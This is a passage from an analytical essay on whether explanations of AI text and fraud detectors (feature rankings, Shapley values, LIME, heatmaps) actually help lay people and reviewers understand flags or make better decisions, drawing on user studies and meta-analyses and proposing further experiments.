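How well people felt they understood the system hardly differed between the formats in either test. In the first test, people shown Shapley charts made the worst predictions, significantly worse than people shown rules. The model could only approve or refuse, so random guessing would have got about four predictions right. Nobody did much better than that, yet the average participant claimed to understand the system fairly well.

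For the second test, Meza Martínez improved the charts and chose new applications that resembled the ones people had studied. People's predictions improved a lot, and the gap between the formats was no longer significant, but felt understanding fell by one point. These changes can't be attributed to the charts alone, because the model was also more likely to refuse the applications in the second test, which may have made people like the system less and made its decisions easier to guess. Still, felt and tested understanding would not have moved in opposite directions if one tracked the other at all closely.

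In a later laboratory test, 19 people, nearly all students, saw all four formats. The Shapley chart, which had done worst in the first test, received the highest average satisfaction, 5.64 out of 7, although the differences were not significant. A company that chose its explanations by asking customers which they liked might well have picked that chart.

### Accurate explanations and unsure readers

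Nobody appears to have exactly repeated Chromik and colleagues' experiment in 2025 or 2026. The closest recent study, *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), was preregistered and involved 200 people with degrees, about two-thirds of whom had no technical background.

Participants looked at wavy lines that a simulated AI sorted into two classes. The classification depended on one short stretch of each line, which held either a peak or a valley. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line the AI had supposedly used. For some participants, the heatmap covered exactly the right stretch. For others, it was shifted so that only 85, 70 or 55 percent of it overlapped that stretch. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted how the AI would classify 20 new lines.

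With perfectly accurate heatmaps, people predicted the AI's decisions correctly 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Of the 51 people, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 right, while many of the others were close to guessing. So an explanation can be completely faithful to the model and still leave about half of its readers unable to predict the model well. Of the 23 who predicted well, only 12 could say what the AI was looking for. When the heatmaps were only 70 or 55 percent accurate, nearly everyone was close to guessing.

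Here too, people's sense that they understood was a poor guide to whether they did. Among people whose heatmaps were only 55 percent accurate, 37 percent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Ratings of understanding tracked test scores only when the heatmaps were perfectly accurate, and then mostly among people who were already doing well. A flagged student can't tell how faithful her explanation is, so her feeling of having understood it is weak evidence that she has.

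The task was artificial, with no real model and no table of features. But the heatmap resembled a feature ranking in that it showed where the AI had looked but not how it had used what it found. The participants also had an advantage over Ana because they could see the line itself and had 20 chances to learn.

### When explanations do help

Explanations can still be useful. Three of the four groups in the French study felt that they understood more than people in the other group, or could at least do more with what they knew, and they were partly right. People shown Shapley values learned which facts had counted against them. The scorecard roughly tripled people's scores on what to change, and counterfactuals doubled them. A student who receives any of these explanations is probably better off than one who receives only a flag.

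Practice and extra examples also help. In Baer and colleagues' study, the group with accurate heatmaps did reliably better than chance by the seventh practice round. Many of Chromik and colleagues' participants valued being tested, and 85 percent of the moderated group agreed that the procedure had helped them judge their own understanding. One participant expected to do much better on a second attempt.

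Jalali, Haslhofer and colleagues (2023), in *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods*, found that people predicted a model's decisions better when they saw some of its mistakes and some counterfactual examples alongside ordinary explanations. The model was a neural network that sorted homes by price. The 46 participants had technical training, though most had never used explanation methods, so lay users might gain less. The participants found Shapley values harder to understand for cases near the border between two classes. This matters for detectors because people have most reason to dispute cases that barely reach the threshold, such as those of Ana and Ben, who both scored exactly the minimum for a flag.

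In an early trial, the same researchers noticed that people relied on their existing beliefs about things like crime rates instead of reading the explanation, so they replaced the feature names with codes. This is good experimental design, but a university can't hide the feature names from its students, who will have firm opinions about what spelling mistakes reveal.

Added text made the lay people who tried ContextualSHAP feel they understood more, but nobody tested what they had learned from it. Meza Martínez and Mädche argue that fixed explanations leave lay users with too little understanding, so they designed an interactive system. It may help, but users of Chromik and colleagues' interactive table still overestimated what they knew.

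Training is a more realistic remedy for reviewers than for the people they review. A university could give its teachers an hour of practice cases with feedback every year, but Ana will probably see only one explanation, at a time when she is under stress.

### A test that would settle it

Researchers have often said that a forest's feature ranking can't explain a single case. In *An Interactive Visual Tool to Enhance Understanding of Random Forest Predictions*, Gurung, Lindgren and Boström (2020) called such rankings "rather generic", built a tool to replace them, and tried it on five experts at a truck manufacturer. They assumed that rankings were weak and did not test this. State and colleagues showed a forest's global chart only to lawyers, and Xuan and colleagues showed lay participants importance charts for simpler models.

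A better experiment would use one forest and one set of flagged cases, and randomly assign lay participants to one of six conditions: the global ranking, Shapley values, a counterfactual, a sufficient reason, a readable model that makes the same decisions, or no explanation. Baer and colleagues calculated that about 50 people per group were enough to detect a difference of 9 percentage points in their test, so six groups would need around 300 people, which an ordinary research budget could cover.

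The questions should be about individual cases. For the small essay detector, they might include whether Ana's spelling counted for or against her (it counted for her) and whether Ben would have been cleared if he had made some spelling mistakes (he would have). As the twin detector showed, a reader who has only the ranking can't work out either answer, so the scoring has to give credit for "I can't tell from this", which the French study's scoring didn't do. The interesting result would be how many people in the ranking group chose that answer and how many confidently chose a wrong one.

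To be fair to the first view, the test should also include questions about the whole model, such as which measurement an auditor should check first, since the ranking might well be more useful for those. Participants should rate their understanding before and after the questions, to reveal any illusion of understanding. Some should get an explanation for an essay they wrote themselves and the detector really flagged, because all the lay people in these experiments were reading about somebody else or about a loan they had never asked for.

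## Do explanations help people make better detection decisions?

Unlike Ana, her teacher has to decide whether the detector was right to flag the essay. Supporters of attributions and of readable models both expect explanations to help her, because she could dismiss a flag that rests on bad reasons. The fraud experts at Achmea liked their explanations, but nobody checked whether the explanations helped them catch more fraud.

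Explanations can improve decisions only if they help people tell correct flags from wrong ones, which they don't do if they just make people surer of every flag. Suppose machines wrote 80 of 100 flagged essays and students wrote the other 20. A teacher who accepts every flag is right 80 times. If explanations lead her to dismiss ten of the flags, she is right more often only if more than five of those ten were wrong. If a false accusation is three times as bad as a missed case of cheating, dismissing the ten is an improvement as long as at least three were wrong.

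### Three fraud analysts and a deployed forest

The most realistic test on a tree ensemble comes from Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable Machine Learning*. They worked with a large online retailer that uses a random forest to score payments for fraud. The retailer automatically approves payments that score below 500 out of 1,000 and declines those above 617. Analysts review most of those in between, and can approve a payment, decline it or escalate it to a senior colleague.

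The only three professional analysts available for this job reviewed 500 past payments under each of seven conditions. About 15 percent of the payments were fraudulent, as in their ordinary work. In five of the conditions, they saw a list of six features with the payment and its score. Red features raised the score and green ones lowered it. Three of these lists came from real explanation methods: TreeSHAP, LIME and TreeInterpreter, the older path-following method for trees. The other two were placebos, one showing features picked at random and the other showing irrelevant facts, such as the seconds in the payment's timestamp.

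| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Fraud caught | Money lost | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment data only | 76.6% | 48.6% | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Data and score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 81.9% | 38.4% | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 80.9% | 40.5% | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Data, score and LIME | 83.2% | 38.7% | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Data, score and random features | 82.7% | 38.7% | 9.0% | 56 s |
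| Data, score and irrelevant facts | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.7% | 62 s |

The score made the analysts faster and more accurate. Adding an explanation made no significant difference to accuracy or money lost, and TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter slowed the analysts down significantly. Random features did about as well as real explanations.

The times include ten minutes for each escalated payment, to cover the senior colleague's work. The analysts escalated 5.9 percent of payments without the score and 2.2 percent with it, and this drop accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved. So the score saved time mostly by reducing the number of payments the analysts felt unable to decide.

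The researchers preferred the measure in the "money lost" column because a retailer's mistakes differ in cost. They counted a missed $100 fraud as a $300 loss, which includes charges from card companies and the risk of attracting more fraud. They counted declining a genuine $100 payment as an $80 loss, since many customers try another card and come back later. They then divided the losses by what perfect decisions would have earned, counting $400 for every genuine $100 payment because customers return. The researchers estimated these weights, partly by asking the analysts after the experiment.

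Accuracy is a poor guide here. Someone who approved every payment without looking would have been right about 85 percent of the time, a higher accuracy than any in the table. If fraudulent and genuine payments were of similar size, that person would also have lost about 13 percent of the money, more than the loss in any row. Within the table, LIME had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss, because the analysts who saw it declined fewer payments, both fraudulent and genuine.

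Although the explanations didn't improve the analysts' decisions, some did raise their confidence. With the score alone, the analysts were sure of their decision for 24 percent of payments. This rose to 33 percent with TreeInterpreter and 36 percent with LIME. The rise to 27 percent with TreeSHAP could have been due to chance. The placebos didn't raise confidence, and the analysts rated the information in them as much worse, but they decided about as well with placebos as with real explanations.

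Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the forest had picked up the same signals the analysts already looked for, so the explanations gave them little new information. In interviews afterwards, one analyst found the explanations useful for pointing to parts of the data. Another ignored any that didn't make sense and worked faster that way. A third checked each one carefully and expected to speed up if the explanations earned trust. They wanted to know how accurate an explanation had been on earlier payments and whether it matched their team's own practice.

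### What three analysts can show

Only three people took part, but they made 3,500 decisions between them. The researchers assigned payments to conditions at random, so differences between the payments are unlikely to explain the results. The researchers can say with some confidence that this team, at this retailer, got no large benefit from these explanations, but the results don't show how novices would do or whether some kinds of analyst benefit more than others.

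A small benefit is also still possible. With 500 payments in each condition, accuracy with TreeSHAP could be anywhere from about 5 points worse to 4 or 5 points better than with the score alone. Reliably detecting a 3-point gain would take about 2,600 payments per condition. The figures for fraud caught are even less certain because each condition contained only about 75 frauds. The drop from 49 to 38 percent with TreeSHAP could easily be due to chance.

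The order of the conditions causes another problem. The analysts all saw the data alone first, then the score, then TreeSHAP and the other explanations, and finally the placebos. Practice could account for some of the improvement from the first condition to the second. The analysts may also have learned to ignore explanations before they saw the placebos, which would make random features look better than they are. They got no feedback, though in their normal work they regularly hear about their mistakes. With feedback, they might have learned when an explanation was worth reading.

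### The same analysts, a different result

A year earlier, the same three analysts had done the same task in a study that seemed more favourable to explanations, *How can I choose an explainer?* (Jesus, Bento and colleagues, 2021). Their accuracy was 62 percent with the payment data alone, 51 percent when they also had the score, and between 57 and 60 percent when they also had an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues describe this last increase as statistically significant, but Jesus and colleagues reported that it was not.

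The earlier experiment differed from real work in two main ways. Half of the payments were fraudulent, and the researchers judged decisions by accuracy, which treats all mistakes as equally bad. The analysts also had to approve or decline every payment and could not escalate any. People who expect about one payment in seven to be fraudulent will probably approve too many when half are, and these analysts did miss most of the fraud.

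But the unusual mix doesn't explain everything. It is possible to take the analysts' rates of catching fraud and of wrongly declining genuine payments, and work out how accurate they would have been with 15 percent fraud:

| 2021 study | Fraud caught | Genuine payments declined | Accuracy in the study | Accuracy with 15% fraud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 36% | 16% | 62% | 77% |
| Data and score | 25% | 20% | 51% | 72% |
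| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 31% | 12% | 60% | 79% |

With data alone, the corrected 2021 figure of 77 percent is almost identical to the later study's 76.6, and with TreeSHAP it is only a little lower than the later study's. The large difference is in the condition with the score alone, where the figure was 72 percent in 2021 and 82 percent in 2022. So explanations looked helpful in 2021 mainly because the analysts did so badly just before they got them. The scores may have confused them at first, since every payment under review had a middling one. The low figure could also be due to chance, because that condition had only 200 payments. The 2022 result deserves more weight because its conditions were larger and closer to the real job.

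The earlier study also compared the explanations themselves. TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter shared about half of their listed features, and LIME and TreeInterpreter shared less than a quarter. LIME used only 34 of the 111 available features, and one feature appeared in nearly 90 percent of its explanations. The analysts said LIME did less than the other methods to speed up their reviews. Jesus and colleagues think this was because its explanations varied so little from payment to payment. A global ranking would not vary at all, since every analyst would see the same list for every payment.

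### Predicting a text detector

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) reports the most relevant experiment on machine-written text. It used forward simulation, in which participants predict a detector's output for a text, not who wrote it. The participants were 36 students with a background in computer science, 27 of whom had never worked with explanation methods. All three detectors relied on neural language models, not trees, and every explanation was local.

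The experiment had four phases:

1. Participants saw 18 texts with the detector's decision on each.
2. They predicted the detector's decisions on 18 new texts.
3. They saw the first 18 texts again, now with explanations.
4. They predicted the decisions on the second 18 texts again.

The same people labelled the same texts in the second and fourth phases, so the change between the two shows what they gained from the explanations, although practice could also contribute. The researchers made the task easier by pairing each new text with an explained one that had a similar explanation. Without this pairing, a person might study 18 explanations and never see the same features again.

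Each participant saw one of three kinds of explanation. LIME marked the ten most influential words, SHAP scored every word, and Anchor gave a rule such as "texts with these words usually get this label".

| Explanation | Correct before | Correct after | "I understand why" (1–5) | "This will help me predict" (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 | 3.31 |
| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 | 2.51 |
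| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 | 2.84 |

People who saw LIME explanations got significantly worse at predicting the detector's output, yet they rated the explanations highest. The small gains with SHAP and Anchor could be due to chance. Only 12 people saw each method, and the significance test treated their 216 predictions as independent, so even the LIME result is less certain than it looks.

LIME might have misled them, though, because its explanations did not reliably reflect the detector's decisions. The researchers also built texts by mixing sentences from human and machine sources. If a detector called such a text machine-written, a faithful explanation should give its highest score to a word from a machine-written sentence. SHAP passed this test 69 percent of the time and LIME 55 percent, no better than random scores. LIME also gave quite different explanations when run repeatedly on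 the same text. Its short list of ten words may simply have been more pleasant to read than a score for every word.

Schoenegger and colleagues advise against giving these combinations of detectors and explanations to untrained people, though they see some value in them for researchers inspecting a model. A tree ensemble with readable features might be easier to predict than a neural network, so the result doesn't directly apply to tree ensembles. But the participants knew much more about computing than most teachers, and each had 18 explained examples.

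Forward simulation, which measures whether people can predict a detector's output, is a good test of understanding but a poor substitute for testing decisions, because people can predict a detector's output without knowing when it is wrong. Anyone who learns the one-sentence rule for the small essay detector can predict all of its flags, but will still not know that Ana wrote her own essay. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2020) in which success at forward simulation did not predict whether explanations helped people with the real task.

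### Fake hotel reviews

Lay people have also tried to detect deceptive texts themselves. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, used 1,600 reviews of hotels in Chicago. Half were genuine, and paid writers who had only imagined their stay produced the rest. A linear model, which adds up a weight for each word, classified 87 percent of the test reviews correctly. Groups of 80 online workers then judged 20 reviews each, with different kinds of help:

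| Help | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 51.1% |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| Verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| Verdict and heatmap of important words | 72.5% |
| Verdict and a statement that the model is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Adding the heatmap to the verdict raised people's accuracy by more than ten points, but this may be only because they followed the model more often. People were barely better than a coin toss on their own and the model was right 87 percent of the time, so anything that made them follow it more often would have raised their accuracy. With the heatmap, they followed it for 78.7 percent of the reviews. If they had done so with no idea of when it was wrong, they would have been right 71 percent of the time, almost the same as the 72.5 percent they achieved. A plain statement of the model's accuracy worked about as well as the heatmap. Even a heatmap of randomly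 chosen words made people follow the model more, though not as much as a real one.

This kind of help would be dangerous with a less accurate detector. Lai and Tan also told some workers, falsely, that the model was only 50 percent accurate. These workers still followed it more often than workers who were told nothing about its accuracy, though the effect largely disappeared when the researchers added that the model was right "5 out of 10 times". A teacher who sees a neat chart beside a flag could also become more likely to accept the flag, whatever the chart contains.

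In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (Lai, Liu and Tan, 2020), the same research group tried teaching people before they judged the reviews. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing global guidance on lay people. One group of 80 online workers spent at least 30 seconds reading guidelines drawn from research on such models. According to the guidelines, fake reviews contain more superlatives and more about things outside the hotel, such as husbands and vacations, while genuine ones contain more about its layout. Other groups studied ten example reviews with the important words coloured.

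After reading the guidelines, people classified about 60 percent of new reviews correctly without further help, significantly more than people with no training. The examples worked about as well, and combining them with the guidelines brought no reliable further improvement. Of the 400 people who had any training, 74 percent called it useful, though the improvement was modest and the model was still about 25 percentage points more accurate. In a smaller study with 16 graduate students, those who had read the guidelines remembered and applied some of them, but complained that there were too many to keep in mind.

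Unlike a feature ranking, the guidelines were in plain sentences and showed which way each feature pointed. In the researchers' next experiment, everyone had the same training, and some people then saw the ten most important words of each new review marked in blue, with darker shades for more important words. Like the bars in Ana's chart, this highlighting showed importance but not direction, and it made no significant difference to accuracy. When the colors also showed direction, with red for words that pointed to a fake review and green for words that pointed to a genuine one, accuracy rose to about 70 percent.

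Part of the benefit of colour may again come from people following the model. A reader who sees seven red words and three green ones can guess the model's verdict without understanding the words, which is why the 2018 study's heatmaps did not show which verdict each word supported. Still, 26 of the 320 people who saw coloured words did better than the model on their 20 reviews, compared with 2 of the 480 in the experiment where nobody had help while judging.

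Many participants also couldn't see why the words mattered. "Chicago" was a strong sign of a fake review, probably because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city, while real guests mention particular places. One student who had studied the coloured examples said they "can't seem to find a rhyme or reason" for the words.

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024) studied this difficulty with 300 online workers in *Why is "Problems" Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*. Their models classified product reviews as positive or negative rather than detecting wrongdoing, but the puzzling words were global features. "Fit", for instance, predicted a negative review because buyers mention the fit of a car part mainly when it is bad. A pie chart of how often a word appeared in each kind of review was enough for people to identify which sentiment it predicted, but they didn't find the chart helpful or trustworthy.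 They could explain the connection better when they also saw example reviews or typical phrases. A university that publishes a feature-importance ranking could similarly show a few real sentences beside each bar.

### Hundreds of experiments together

Experiments disagree so much that a reader could cite one to support either side. *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), for example, supports the view that explanations help. A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, so it is less open to this kind of selective citation.

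*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI help did clearly better than people alone, but on average worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations made no significant difference. An older meta-analysis of 44 studies, described in *Explain To Decide*, also found no significant difference between AI help with and without explanations.

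In one of the 106 experiments, people working with an AI did worse at spotting fake hotel reviews than the AI alone. People were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent and the two together 69 percent. On photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with an AI that was also 73 percent accurate. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI. If so, a teacher who can't recognise machine-written text is likely to struggle to correct a detector, whether or not it comes with explanations.

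The same three researchers published a much larger analysis, *AutoAnalysis*, in October 2026, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers and, unlike the 2024 analysis, found that explanations were associated with larger improvements over people working alone. This is weak evidence about tree ensembles, because the analysis included only generative AI, such as chatbots, and excluded simpler predictive models. A chatbot's explanation can also contain facts and arguments that a list of features can't. The researchers call this part of their analysis exploratory, since the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in many ways. On average, people working with AI still did worse than the better of the two alone.

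Smaller studies from the last two years suggest that the kind of explanation matters. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 30 percent of the people who saw only an AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar for people who also saw a neutral explanation, but lower for those whose explanations the researchers had written to be either more persuasive or less persuasive. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which feature-based explanations tended to make people accept more of an AI's wrong answers.

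Instead of explaining the AI's advice, an organisation can ask the person and the AI to judge separately and then combine their answers. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) applied this method to older data and found it more accurate than explained advice in 11 of 16 comparisons. For expert dermatologists, explanations did not improve accuracy over plain advice, while combining separate judgements improved it by 3 percentage points. The method did worse on the fake hotel reviews, where people alone were hardly better than chance. A university could try it with little effort by having teachers record their own opinion of an essay before they see the flag.

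*Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) offers a plausible reason for the mixed results. An explanation can improve a decision only if it contains useful information that the person doesn't already have from the case and the AI's prediction. The researchers reanalysed an experiment on deceptive text and found that all three kinds of explanation had helped. In another experiment, where readers judged whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little that the readers hadn't already noticed. The fraud analysts seem closer to these readers, because they already knew what suspicious payments look like.

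### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Supporters of explanations can reply that explanations matter even if they don't improve average accuracy. Ana needs to find the mistake in her own case, and one successful appeal would hardly change her teacher's average across 500 essays. People also keep their right to reasons even when the reasons don't improve the statistics, just as a court has to explain a conviction even if written judgments don't make judges more accurate.

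This is a strong reply, but it relies on a different claim about people, that explanations help them contest decisions. None of the experiments above tested that claim. A student who did use a chatbot could also use the same note to write a convincing appeal.

The case for using explanations to audit models is better supported. Pudasaini and colleagues found from global rankings that their forest relied on paragraph counts, and Schoenegger and colleagues recommended SHAP for inspecting models.

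Explanations may also teach people to do the task better themselves. The hotel guidelines had a small effect of this kind, but the researchers tested it only a few minutes later. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) treats learning and accuracy as separate outcomes. Its explanations contrast the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have given, which is close to what Miller recommended. From such an explanation, a teacher might learn that the detector flagged an essay for the even length of its sentences, rather than for the rare words that probably made her suspicious.

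Each of these purposes needs its own measure:

| Purpose | What to measure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing flags | Cost of wrong decisions, and time | Reviewers who see only the score |
| Contesting a flag | Share of wrong flags overturned, and share of right ones | Appeals without an explanation |
| Auditing a detector | Planted faults found, and false alarms | Auditors who see only error rates |
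| Learning the task | Accuracy on new cases with no help, weeks later | People who practised without explanations |
| Understanding the detector | Forward simulation | People who saw decisions without explanations |

If a study compares explained advice with no advice at all, any improvement may come entirely from the model's score rather than the explanation. Comparing real explanations with a placebo, such as the randomly chosen features in the fraud study, shows whether people benefit from the content of an explanation or only from having something to read.

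### Putting appeals to the test

A university could test in one experiment whether explanations help writers contest flags and teachers review them. Volunteers would write essays under supervision, half of them with a chatbot, so the researchers would know who had used one. A forest would score the essays, and each flagged writer would randomly receive one of five things: the flag alone, the global ranking, attributions, a note with a sufficient reason and a counterfactual, or a placebo note about randomly chosen features. The writers would then appeal, and teachers who didn't know who had used a chatbot would decide the appeals.

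Suppose that without the explanatory notes, the teachers accept 30 percent of appeals from honest writers and 20 percent from cheats. If the notes raise these figures to 50 and 20 percent, they help the teachers tell the two groups apart, as their supporters hope. If the figures rise to 50 and 40 percent, the notes have made both groups' appeals more persuasive, and the teachers are no better at telling them apart.

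It would be hard to find enough honest writers who had been wrongly flagged. Reliably detecting a rise from 30 to 50 percent would take about 100 of them in each group, or 500 in all. The stylometric forest of Aityan and colleagues wrongly flagged about 5 percent of human essays, so at that rate the university would need 10,000 honest essays. If it lowered the threshold for the experiment so that the forest flagged a quarter of honest essays, it would need only 2,000, but the extra flags would be weaker and perhaps easier to contest than real ones.
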